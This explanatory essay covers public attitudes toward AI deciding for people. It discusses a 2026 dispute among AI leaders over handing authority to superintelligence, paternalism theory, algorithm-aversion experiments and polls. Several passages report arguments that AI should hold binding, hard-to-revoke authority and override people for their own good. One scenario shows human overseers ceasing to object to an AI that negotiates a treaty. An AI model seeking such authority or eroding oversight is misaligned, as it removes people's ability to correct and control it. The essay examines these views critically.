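# Public attitudes toward letting AI make personal and political decisions for people

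## What does it mean to let AI decide for people?

Researchers who study public attitudes toward AI decision-making ask how much authority people would give AI over decisions they now make themselves or leave to doctors, advisers and elected politicians. In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued publicly over much the same question, whether humanity should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities.

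### The dispute of November 2026

In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published on 25 November, Madison Mills (2026) reported on a view common inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. They argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases, prevent disasters or keep people from harming themselves better than any human can, refusing it control becomes irrational and perhaps unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars: if statistics show that the cars are safer, people should drive far less, if at all.

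Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei told *The New York Times* that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Rival executives objected, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", as Castro reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already attacked the same outlook in a Harvard lecture, later published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline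 Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry share an intuition that AI will end up running companies and governments, but don't necessarily think this is good. Anyone reading a survey also has to separate expectation from approval, since a respondent can expect AI to take over and dread it.

Amodei answered within hours, calling it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mills's second article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), reports his central point that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He distinguished governing a society from completing a task. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the same words Altman had used, as Constantin noted in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026). Amodei thought that letting AI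 drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish was often desirable but sometimes needed limits. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same products as everyone else, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed about the slogans.

The reply did not address Amodei's earlier remarks, as The Straits Times pointed out in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), and Axios stood by its reporting. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. On 5 December Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that readers can fairly infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that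 other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

Williams adds that handover, though popular in AI circles around San Francisco, is extremely unpopular with the general public. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, asks at what point most of humanity is supposed to consent. The public dispute did little to address either point. Castro cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, but this is evidence of how popular the AI industry is and hardly any evidence of who people think should make which decisions.

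### Paternalism, soft and hard

The argument about keeping people from harming themselves is part of an old debate over paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice without their consent and for their own good. The best-known opponent of paternalism is the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. He argued in *On Liberty* that society may use power over an adult against their will only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant".

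A standard modern account, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, has three conditions. X acts paternalistically toward Y by doing or omitting Z when

- Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
- X acts without Y's consent;
- X acts only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's good.

The first condition covers not only force but also lying and withholding information that Y has a right to have, so an AI doctor that concealed a treatment option would meet it. The second condition excludes help that people have asked for. The third excludes most criminal law and pollution control, which protect other people. Someone who would welcome an AI judge in burglary trials is therefore not expressing a view on paternalism.

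Philosophers use Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge to distinguish soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism permits stopping him only to find out whether he knows about the damage and is acting voluntarily. If he knows and still wants to cross, he must be free to go. Hard paternalism at least sometimes permits stopping him even then. An AI pharmacist practises soft paternalism if it delays a prescription until the patient has understood the warning, and hard paternalism if it still refuses the drug after that. The proposal for benevolent AI rule requires hard paternalism. Nudges, such as enrolling employees in a pension by default while letting them leave, don't amount to either kind, because they change how options are presented without removing any.

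Paternalists also differ over whether to correct only people's means or their ends too. Weak paternalists would correct only the means, so they might require someone who values safety above convenience to wear a seat belt. Strong paternalists would also correct the ends, and would require a helmet even for a motorcyclist who really does prefer the wind in their hair to being safer. If an AI predicts accidents better than people do, there is an obvious case for letting it judge means. It is much less clear how that skill would help it judge whether the pleasure of riding without a helmet is worth the risk.

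*Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) sets out two liberal objections to paternalism. The first is practical, that allowing paternalism does more harm, or at least less good, in the long run than forbidding it. The second is that paternalism violates a right of autonomy, whatever the results. A sufficiently capable and well-meaning AI could in principle answer the first objection but not the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also allows that making one's own decisions may itself be part of a good life. If it is, even the premise that the AI makes people better off is disputable, and survey respondents told to accept that premise may reject it without saying so.

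### Advice, delegation and override

AI can have three levels of authority over a decision, depending on what the person can still do about it. The examples below are invented.

| Level | What people can still do | In medicine | In politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Ignore it | An app recommends a statin and the patient declines | An AI drafts a budget and parliament votes it down |
| Delegation | Take the decision back | A diabetic lets an AI set insulin doses and can return to manual control | A council lets an AI allocate school places and can end the arrangement by a vote |
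| Override | Nothing that changes the result | An AI keeps a patient in hospital who understands the risk of leaving and wants to go | An AI cancels a cut in pension contributions that voters chose, because it would leave them poor in old age |

When AI only advises, people keep the final say, meaning they can accept or reject a decision before it takes effect. When people delegate to AI, they give up the final say case by case but can take it back. Only override meets the definition of paternalism, because people who delegate have consented.

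In practice the levels overlap. *Types of handoff to AIs*, a draft posted on the forum LessWrong, counts a decision as handed over when a human is technically "in the loop" but does whatever the AI recommends. Its large-scale example comes from *AI 2027*, a published scenario of very fast AI progress. An American AI negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and the human committee in charge doesn't object, because each earlier objection ended with the AI patiently explaining why the committee was wrong. Formally, the AI has only advised the committee. Delegation can also become difficult to reverse. A reader of *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, another LessWrong post, commented that keeping human decision-making institutions in existence may not be enough to allow a later "handback", because they can atrophy. Survey questions that give a human the final say usually don't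 specify how often that human would overrule the AI.

### What a favourable answer can mean

Polls tend not to distinguish between four attitudes: believing that AI is competent, trusting its motives, being willing to delegate to it, and accepting that it may overrule you. A driver may think that a navigation app is better than anyone at finding routes, suspect it of favouring routes past its advertisers, follow it anyway, and refuse to buy a car that wouldn't let them leave the recommended route. This driver would tell a pollster that AI makes better decisions about routes, but that answer wouldn't show support for letting AI overrule drivers.

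Trust and willingness to delegate also differ in less everyday cases. *Types of handoff to AIs* compares an AI to a candidate for chief executive of a charity, who might be perfectly honest and obedient and still have values that would take the organisation somewhere its board does not want to go. The board trusts the candidate but is right not to hire them. The same draft describes governments in an arms race that put AI in charge of strategy without much trust in it, because every alternative looks worse.

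Supporting a policy is also different from consenting to be subject to it. A person can favour an AI that blocks gamblers' bank cards without ever expecting to gamble. A majority also cannot consent for the minority. If 80 per cent of a country voted to let an AI veto unhealthy purchases, those voters would arguably have chosen to restrict themselves, but the policy would be fully paternalistic towards the other 20 per cent.

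In politics, people may accept a government because they have a say in it, which political scientists call input legitimacy, or because it produces good results, which they call output legitimacy. The view Mills reports from inside Anthropic is an argument from output legitimacy, while Amodei's reply put input legitimacy first. Survey respondents use both standards, often without knowing which one a question involves, and this is one reason headline figures for support for AI in government differ so widely.

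### The full proposal

The essayist Scott Alexander, whom Teslo quotes, has described an unusually complete version of benevolent AI rule. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that its aims matched what they would want, Alexander would rather let it choose a direction for humanity. He asks why people should not simply tell it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

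A proposal to let AI decide for people has five features. The AI is benevolent, meaning it aims at the good of the people it governs and not at anyone's profit. It is competent, which here means better than those people at judging what will serve their good. Its decisions are binding, even on someone who understands them and refuses. Its authority is hard to revoke, like that of a chief executive whom the board tries to dismiss but can't. Its scope is wide, covering health, money and law together, unlike an insulin pump, which manages only one hormone.

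Hardly any study describes an AI with all five features. When a question doesn't mention benevolence and competence, respondents probably picture the AI they know, or the company that sells it, and support is lower than it would be for the ideal. When a question leaves out binding force, permanence or breadth, it describes a milder proposal, so support is probably higher. A single percentage from an ordinary poll is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on support for the full proposal.

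### How researchers measure these attitudes

The quality of a poll depends first on who answers. For a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random from the population. With 1,000 respondents, chance can move a result near 50 per cent by about three points either way, a margin pollsters can calculate. An opt-in panel consists of people who volunteered for online surveys, often for small payments. Weighting can match them to the population by age, sex or education, but it can't correct for whatever made them volunteer. Ease with technology is probably one reason, and it could affect their answers about AI.

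Experiments suffer less from this problem. In a vignette experiment, participants read about an invented case whose details vary at random. For example, half may read that a doctor overruled a patient, and half that an AI did. Because chance decides who reads which version, the wording explains any difference between the halves, even in an opt-in panel. If 30 per cent accept the AI's decision and 45 per cent the doctor's, the 15-point gap is more reliable than either figure. A conjoint experiment varies several features at once. Participants might choose between two systems for allocating housing that differ in accuracy, cost and whether a human can reverse the decision. Over many such choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers a system's chance of being chosen.

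Many experiments report their results as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. If people on average rate a doctor's decision 4.6 out of 7 for fairness and an AI's 4.0, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, then d is 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Readers can use d to compare studies that used different scales, but it doesn't show how many people would accept the decision.

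People face no consequences for their answers to a questionnaire. Incentivised experiments address this by attaching real consequences to choices, usually money, so that a participant who ignores a good algorithm earns less. But the sums are mostly small, and ethical rules require researchers to obtain participants' consent and let them leave at any time. These experiments therefore can't place people under an authority they are unable to revoke, and the only available evidence on that feature of the proposal is how people respond to a description of it.

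## When do people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's?

The oldest experiments come from psychologists who wanted to know why people ignore good predictions. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, trace the problem to a 1954 book by Paul Meehl, who reviewed 20 studies that compared human predictions with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were better at forecasting outcomes such as academic success and parole violations. In 2000, a review of 136 studies put their average advantage at 10 per cent. Experts and lay people often still preferred human judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues used the term algorithm aversion for this preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs as well or better.

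In this research, an algorithm can be any fixed procedure for turning data into a forecast. The early experiments mostly used statistical models or averages of other people's guesses, which are far cruder than today's AI.

### Losing faith after an error

Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people give up on algorithms only after seeing them make a mistake. They ran five studies in which participants could earn money for accurate forecasts. In the first, 361 people in a University of Pennsylvania laboratory played the role of business school admissions officers. For each of a series of real past applicants, they read eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how the applicant had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model forecast the same rankings from the same facts.

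The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One made 15 practice forecasts and learned how far off each one was. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw its errors. A third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for the next ten applicants. The bonus was a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

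The model was the better choice for all four groups. It would have earned the average participant $1.78, compared with $1.38 from their own forecasts. But people who had watched the model were much less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same happened when participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, a task on which people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. It also happened when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

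People who had seen both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though across the five studies 83 per cent of them had seen it beat the human. When Dietvorst and colleagues looked only at participants who had seen the model win, the drop in choosing it was still statistically clear in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

Participants seem to have judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the largest study, with 1,036 people, average confidence in the model was 3.75 out of 5 among those who had no practice and 3.34 among those who had only watched it. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.92 among those who had no practice and 2.78 among those who had only seen their own, larger errors, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Unrealistic expectations probably contributed, since people without practice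 expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right and it placed six. But disappointment that the model was imperfect doesn't explain everything. Even among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to get a perfect answer, 63 per cent chose it if they had not seen it perform and 55 per cent if they had.

Support for putting AI in charge of other people's lives may depend on when people are asked. A poll taken before the AI has decided anything measures confidence in a system that has not yet made a visible mistake. An AI that managed pensions or hospital admissions for a whole country would make some mistakes in public, even if it made far fewer than the officials it replaced.

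The models in these studies were only moderately accurate, which limits how far the warning applies. In the student task, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the real outcomes, compared with 0.16 for people's forecasts (1 would be perfect). Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledged that people might keep using an algorithm many times more accurate than they are, even after it made an error. They did not think the question urgent, since algorithms rarely had a bigger lead in practice. That was fair for the statistical formulas of 2015, but it leaves open how people would respond to the kind of AI that advocates have in mind today.

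### Weighing the same advice from a person and an algorithm

Most participants in the 2015 paper who had not seen the model perform chose to rely on it, though many later writers cited the paper as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) pointed this out in *Algorithm appreciation*, then measured what people do before they have any feedback. They used the term algorithm appreciation for people's tendency to give more weight to the same judgement when they think it comes from an algorithm than when they think it comes from a person.

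Their main measure was the weight of advice. A participant makes a first estimate, receives advice, and then makes a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance toward the advice that the participant moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses 100, receives advice that the answer is 140, and changes their guess to 120. The weight they gave the advice is (120 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.5, meaning they moved halfway toward it. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely. In earlier research, people typically moved only 30 to 35 per cent of the way toward another person's advice, although moving halfway would usually have made them more accurate.

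In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. All of them then received the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Some read that this was the average estimate of earlier participants, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. The average weight of advice was 0.30 when the advice was attributed to people and 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm (d = 0.42). In the example above, these averages would give final estimates of 112 and 118.

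Logg and colleagues found the same preference when participants forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 for the algorithm, 0.21 for people) and when they predicted how attractive and funny a stranger would find a potential date (0.38 and 0.26). The team also described the dating experiment to 119 researchers, most of them reached through a mailing list for the study of judgement and decision-making, and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers wrongly expected participants to give more weight to people than to the algorithm.

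Appreciation in this sense is relative, though. Even with advice from an algorithm, the average participant stayed closer to their own first guess than to the advice. In another experiment, the algorithm combined the estimates of 314 people. It was so much better informed than any one participant that adopting its answer outright was the sensible choice, but participants gave it a weight of only 0.34.

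Logg and colleagues then borrowed the airline task from the 2015 paper and asked 403 people whose estimate should determine their bonus. The algorithm was chosen by 88 per cent when the alternative was another participant's estimate, and by 66 per cent when it was their own. The second figure is more relevant to paternalism, because a paternalist replaces a person's own choice. It is still a clear majority, but these people had no stake in how many passengers flew out of Ohio and no reason to think they knew much about it.

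People who considered themselves knowledgeable behaved differently. In the last of the six experiments, 301 members of the public and 70 professionals in American national security estimated a man's weight and forecast business and political events, such as whether Britain would start the formal process of leaving the European Union by a given date. The public again gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals largely disregarded both, and their forecasts after advice from the algorithm were less accurate than the public's. If expertise makes people less willing to take advice, this matters for benevolent AI rule, since most adults arguably regard themselves as the leading expert on their own life.

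### Facts, feelings and stakes

People's preference also depends on the kind of decision. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) argue in *Let the Machine Decide* that people see machines as capable of logic but not of intuition or emotion, and so trust them more with tasks that seem objective. Participants rated algorithms above human experts for analysing data and giving directions, but below them for hiring employees and recommending romantic partners. They were also less willing to rely on algorithms when a bad result would have serious consequences.

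This work included two online field studies with over 56,000 participants in total. In one field test, Castelo and colleagues ran advertisements for financial and dating advice, some offering a human adviser and others an algorithm. For financial advice, the click rates were almost the same, at 1.8 per cent for the human and 1.6 per cent for the algorithm. For dating advice, they were 2.1 and 0.5 per cent. People who saw the advertisements did not know they were in a study, so they had no reason to try to please a researcher. But a click shows curiosity about an adviser and does not commit anyone to following the advice.

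How objective a task seems depends partly on how someone describes it. In an experiment on predicting a stock index, participants who read that share prices follow numerical indicators relied on the algorithm more (0.41) than participants who read that prices follow feelings and intuition (0.22). The gap almost vanished (0.36 and 0.40) when participants had first read that algorithms can create art and recognise emotions. In a further test with two Facebook advertisements for an algorithm's dating advice, Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* found that more people clicked when they read that quantifiable data was the best way to choose a partner.

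These results are in some tension with those of Logg and colleagues, whose participants preferred an algorithm's advice about attraction. The difference may be that Logg and colleagues asked for a prediction about two strangers, which participants could treat as a puzzle with a right answer, while the advertisements offered readers help with their own dating. A paternalistic decision is like the advertisements in this respect, because it always concerns the life of the person who has to accept it.

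Political decisions are hard to place on this scale. Forecasting next year's tax revenue looks objective, but deciding whom to tax does not. If an AI presented both as calculations, people might accept its decision about whom to tax more readily than they should. The stock index experiment suggests that presenting them this way could have that effect.

### Pooling the studies

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people's preference depends on whether they think AI is more capable than a human at the task, and whether they think the task requires attention to them as individuals. On average, people preferred AI when they saw it as more capable and personalisation as unnecessary (d = 0.27), and preferred humans in all other cases (d = −0.50).

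People readily turn to AI to forecast stock trends, according to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025). It contrasts this with skin cancer, where patients often prefer a human doctor even if the AI is more accurate, because they feel that medical decisions depend on their unique circumstances.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combines 440 effect sizes from experiments on how consumers respond to AI, with 76,142 participants in total. Consumers were mildly averse to AI overall (d = −0.21), but the average effect was close to zero in the most recent years. Responses were more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management. People also reacted worse when the technology was called a robot than when it was called an "AI assistant" or an algorithm.

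Each value of d can be converted into the chance that a random participant's rating of an AI is higher than a random participant's rating of a human. If ratings in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, this chance is Φ(d / √2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The formula divides by √2 because the difference between two random ratings varies more than a single rating does. The chance is 50 per cent when the two groups' average ratings are equal. It is about 36 per cent at d = −0.50, 44 per cent at −0.21 and 58 per cent at 0.27.

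These percentages show how much the ratings of AI and humans overlap, which is a great deal even when d is −0.50. They are not the share of people who would choose AI. If every person rated an AI half a standard deviation below a human, everybody would prefer the human, but d would still be −0.50 and the odds still 36 per cent.

In the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues report results for all four combinations of capability and personalisation. The table gives their figures after they removed eight extreme results. The last column gives the range in which the results of four out of five new studies of the same type should fall.

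| Is AI more capable? | Is personalisation necessary? | Average d | Chance that a random AI rating is higher | Range for four in five new studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | 58% | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | 38% | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | 40% | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | 37% | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The second row comes closest to benevolent AI paternalism, in which the AI is better at judging but the decision concerns what is good for a particular person. It is also the only row whose whole range is negative. Superior ability apparently does little to make an AI popular once people feel that the decision has to fit them personally. However, the row contains only 27 results from 14 samples, and its range extended just above zero when Qin and colleagues used a different cutoff between high and low scores.

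They also tested whether a distinction closer to Castelo's could explain the results. Thirteen people rated 93 types of decision for how much logical reasoning and how much emotion each involved. No combination that included either rating significantly predicted appreciation. The idea that people trust machines with logical tasks and humans with emotional ones may therefore be too simple, or tasks may seem emotional because they need personal attention.

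The two meta-analyses have conflicting results on robots. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for algorithms without a body, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that responses to robots were the most negative. The difference may come from the mix of tasks in each collection, since a robot waiter and a driverless bus both count as robots. Qin and colleagues also found stronger appreciation in studies that measured attitudes than in those that measured behaviour, which suggests that people may speak more warmly of AI than they act towards it. Zehnle and colleagues found that effects of all kinds shrank as experiments came closer to real conditions.

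The pooled evidence is also dated. Qin and colleagues included no articles published after 2022, so almost all of their participants were judging AI from before modern chatbots became widespread. If people now see AI as more capable, some tasks will have moved from the bottom half of the table to the top. People would then switch from preferring humans to preferring AI for those tasks that need no personal attention, but the table gives no reason to expect much change for the others.

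### Liking an adviser and obeying it

Nearly all of these studies measure how much people value an AI's judgement, not how much authority they would accept from it. In the weight of advice experiments, participants always made the final estimate themselves, and ignoring the algorithm could at most make that estimate less accurate. They may have valued the algorithm's advice without being willing to let it decide for them, and may even have welcomed the advice partly because they were free to ignore it.

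Resistance to algorithms can also disappear when people don't have to hand over a decision. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), participants evaluated answers to objective and subjective economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them, and did not systematically favour the human answers. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) begins its list of causes with a desire for agency, meaning that people want to make the choice themselves. Even excellent answers from an AI might not satisfy that desire.

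*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were more willing to use an algorithm when they had some control over its forecasts. In the study, 288 people were asked to forecast the maths results of 20 real school pupils. The researchers told them all that they could use a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among participants who had to accept all the model's forecasts unchanged if they used it, 32 per cent chose it. That share was 76 per cent among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 per cent among those who could overrule the model completely on 10 of the 20 pupils.

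The researchers then tested how little control would be enough. In a second study, with 816 people, 47 per cent accepted the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. The share was 71 per cent when people could adjust each forecast by up to either 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68 per cent when they could adjust it by up to 2. Participants used even these small allowances sparingly, and those allowed 2 percentiles moved the forecasts by 1.33 on average. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people wanted some control over the result but cared little about how much.

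A nearly symbolic say raised acceptance by 20 points or more, but the experiments tested only delegation on a very small scale. Participants agreed to the arrangement beforehand, it ended after 20 forecasts, and the most anyone could gain was five dollars in the first study and 50 cents in the second. The experiments therefore don't show that people would accept being ruled by an AI whose decisions they could only adjust slightly. The power to adjust is also much weaker than the power to refuse. A patient who may change an AI's prescription by 2 per cent still has to take the drug, and nobody has shown that such a patient would feel in control. The result may also be a reason for suspicion, because it suggests that designers can win acceptance for an AI by offering people a choice that changes almost nothing.

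People also want control when the judgement comes from another person. In a supplementary experiment with about 2,000 people, the option to make small adjustments raised the share who would use an algorithm's forecasts from 46 to 69 per cent, and the share who would use another person's forecasts from 21 to 41 per cent. At least some of what looks like aversion to algorithms is therefore reluctance to be bound by anyone else's judgement, which would also apply to a human who made decisions for people's own good.

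Other ways of reducing aversion have generally had smaller effects. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 32 experiments that tried to make people more willing to use algorithms and found an average effect of 0.23, on a scale very similar to Cohen's d. Changing the setting in which people encounter the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55. The approaches they consider most promising include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task as more objective. These are ways to persuade people to use an algorithm they are free to decline, and they have little bearing on what people do when they can't decline it.

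In their third study, Dietvorst and colleagues required half of 818 participants to use a model's forecasts without changing them for a first round of ten forecasts. These participants were less satisfied than those who could adjust the forecasts. They were also slightly less confident that the method worked, but that difference could be due to chance. All participants then learned how well their first round had gone and chose a method for the second. Of those who had been unable to change the forecasts, 12 per cent chose to rely on the model alone again, compared with 30 per cent of those who had been able to adjust them. The gap may be partly due to the design, since the restricted group had made no forecasts of their own and so never learned how bad they were at forecasting. Most of the restricted group still chose to combine the model's forecasts with their own judgement.

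## How many people say they would hand political power to AI?

Participants in the forecasting experiments risked at most a few dollars on an algorithm, but pollsters have asked about giving AI seats in parliament, control of most public policy and command of the world's largest armies. Support ranges from 4 per cent of American adults to 75 per cent of Chinese respondents. Differences in question wording explain a good part of that range.

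### One in four Europeans, then one in two

The best-known European figures come from *European Tech Insights 2019*, a survey by the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain. It asked 2,576 adults in eight countries how they felt about "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country". Twenty-five per cent were somewhat or totally in favour, ranging from 19 per cent in Portugal to 43 per cent in the Netherlands. The respondents answered in January 2019 and belonged to SurveyMonkey's online panel, whose members receive small payments.

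The overall figure is slightly odd, because only Portugal was below 25 per cent and the eight national figures average 29 per cent, with or without weighting by population. IE University does not explain the difference.

IE University's press release, *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, distorted the result by adding a comparison with politicians that the question did not contain. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* repeated the comparison. Someone who wanted ministers to leave only flood defences to an AI and make all other decisions themselves could have answered yes.

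Two years later, the centre asked a different question for IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021): how people would feel about reducing the number of national MPs and "giving those seats" to an AI algorithm that would use their data "to maximise your interests". Across nine European countries, 16 per cent were strongly in favour and 35 per cent somewhat in favour, which add up to the much-quoted 51 per cent. Support was highest in Spain, at 66 per cent, and lowest in Britain, at 31 per cent. Outside Europe, it was 40 per cent in the United States and 75 per cent in China. Over 60 per cent of Europeans aged 25 to 34 supported the idea, while most of those over 55 opposed it.

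That majority is fragile. The centre surveyed 2,769 people in 11 countries in January 2021, or about 250 per country. Even a random sample of 250 has a margin of error of about six points either way, and these people had joined opt-in panels through social media, mailings or referrals from other members. The 51 per cent matches a simple average of the nine countries, in which Estonia counts as much as Germany. Weighting them by population gives about 50 per cent. Respondents also had no "don't know" option. If a tenth of them had chosen one, with the same share from each side, support would have been about 46 per cent.

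A more basic problem is that the question combines two proposals. In *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, the political scientist König (2022) warns that people who agreed may have wanted a smaller parliament, possibly because they were unhappy with politics. A voter who thought there were too many politicians but had no opinion about AI could support having fewer politicians only by also supporting the algorithm. IE University's press release, *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, also overstated the proposal, which was to give up an unspecified number of seats rather than the whole chamber.

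The centre could have measured support for the two proposals separately by asking a random half of the respondents only about cutting seats and the other half about cutting seats and giving them to an AI. If 45 per cent had supported the cut alone and 51 per cent the full proposal, giving the seats to an AI would have added six points of support.

Other answers in the same survey support König's suspicion. The centre told respondents that AI can make decisions "with accuracy often surpassing humans" and asked whether they would prefer a human or an AI to decide various matters. Only 30 per cent of Europeans chose the AI to approve their welfare payments, and about a quarter chose it to grant their mortgage. People who trusted an AI with their country's laws would presumably also trust it with a benefit claim under those laws, so it seems more likely that many respondents simply wanted fewer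 politicians.

A third survey, IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024*, asked about voting rather than parliament. Respondents imagined an app that uses their political opinions to suggest candidates, and said whether they would trust it to vote on their behalf. Across ten European countries, 21 per cent said yes. The table shows the six countries that took part in all three surveys.

| Country | AI makes important national decisions (2019) | AI takes some seats in parliament (2021) | AI app casts your vote (2024) |
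|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 26% | 66% | 11% |
| Italy | 28% | 59% | 16% |
| France | 25% | 52% | 13% |
| Germany | 31% | 46% | 21% |
| Netherlands | 43% | 44% | 30% |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 31% | 7% |

Between 2019 and 2021, support rose by 40 points in Spain, by one in the Netherlands and not at all in Britain. A general warming to AI across Europe would be unlikely to produce such uneven changes. The Netherlands was the most favourable of the six countries in 2019, the second least favourable in 2021 and the most favourable again in 2024. Spain fell from first in 2021 to second last in 2024. The samples are too small for a five-point gap between two countries to mean anything, but chance can hardly explain swings this large. The most likely explanation is that answers to the 2021 question also reflected what people thought of their own parliament.

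The 25 and 51 per cent figures therefore do not show a trend. Besides asking a new question, the centre had changed its panel provider, dropped Ireland and Portugal, and added Estonia, Poland and Sweden.

### Young American voters and AI lawmakers

In a US poll of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, 41 per cent supported giving an advanced AI system control of most public policy, 49 per cent were opposed and 10 per cent were not sure (Rasmussen Reports, *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*, 2025). Support was higher among men (46 per cent) than among women (37 per cent). Rasmussen Reports conducted the poll by telephone and online from 31 October to 2 November 2025, and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored it.

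Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives the full questions. Before the question on lawmakers, respondents read or heard that advances in AI and data collection have led some people to suggest a more influential role for AI in society, and that many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of government officials, agencies and politicians. They then said whether, "if AI continues to improve", they would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI system control most policy decisions. Of the 41 per cent in favour, about half supported the proposal strongly and half somewhat. More than two-thirds of opponents were strongly against it.

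The proposals in the next two questions went further. One was to revise the Constitution so that an AI would determine the rights of individuals and families, including rights to speech, religious practice and property. That question began with a statement that many Americans are dissatisfied with the Constitution and the Supreme Court. Support was 36 per cent and opposition was 56 per cent. The other proposal was to put an AI in command of all the world's largest militaries so that fewer people would die in wars. Support was 35 per cent and opposition was again 56 per cent.

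The question about rights comes closer to benevolent AI paternalism than most others in the polls, because an AI that decides what rights people have could also decide how far they may run their own lives. But the question doesn't describe the AI as benevolent, and respondents could easily have imagined one that would protect their rights better than the Supreme Court does. The military question does state a good purpose, but that purpose is mainly to protect people from each other, which even Mill would have accepted as a reason for using force.

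Donald Kendal, who directs the Emerging Issues Center at the Heartland Institute, which commissioned the poll, told Rasmussen Reports that the results showed an "AI strong man mentality" among young people and a dangerous trajectory for a society that values liberty. The institute wasn't trying to promote AI government, but it still had a reason to want a high number, which would make its warning more persuasive.

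### Most American adults want AI kept out of governing

A few months earlier, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) had reached a very different result in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, a study for the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation. They surveyed 5,023 American adults of all ages from 9 to 15 June 2025, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. The respondents were a probability sample, drawn from a panel that Pew recruits by selecting home addresses at random. After refusals and dropouts at every stage, only 3 per cent of the people Pew tried to recruit answered the survey. Weighting corrects for some of the resulting imbalance.

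Survey respondents said whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in each of ten areas. For "making decisions about how to govern the country", 60 per cent chose no role, 23 per cent a small role and 4 per cent a big role. Most of the rest were unsure.

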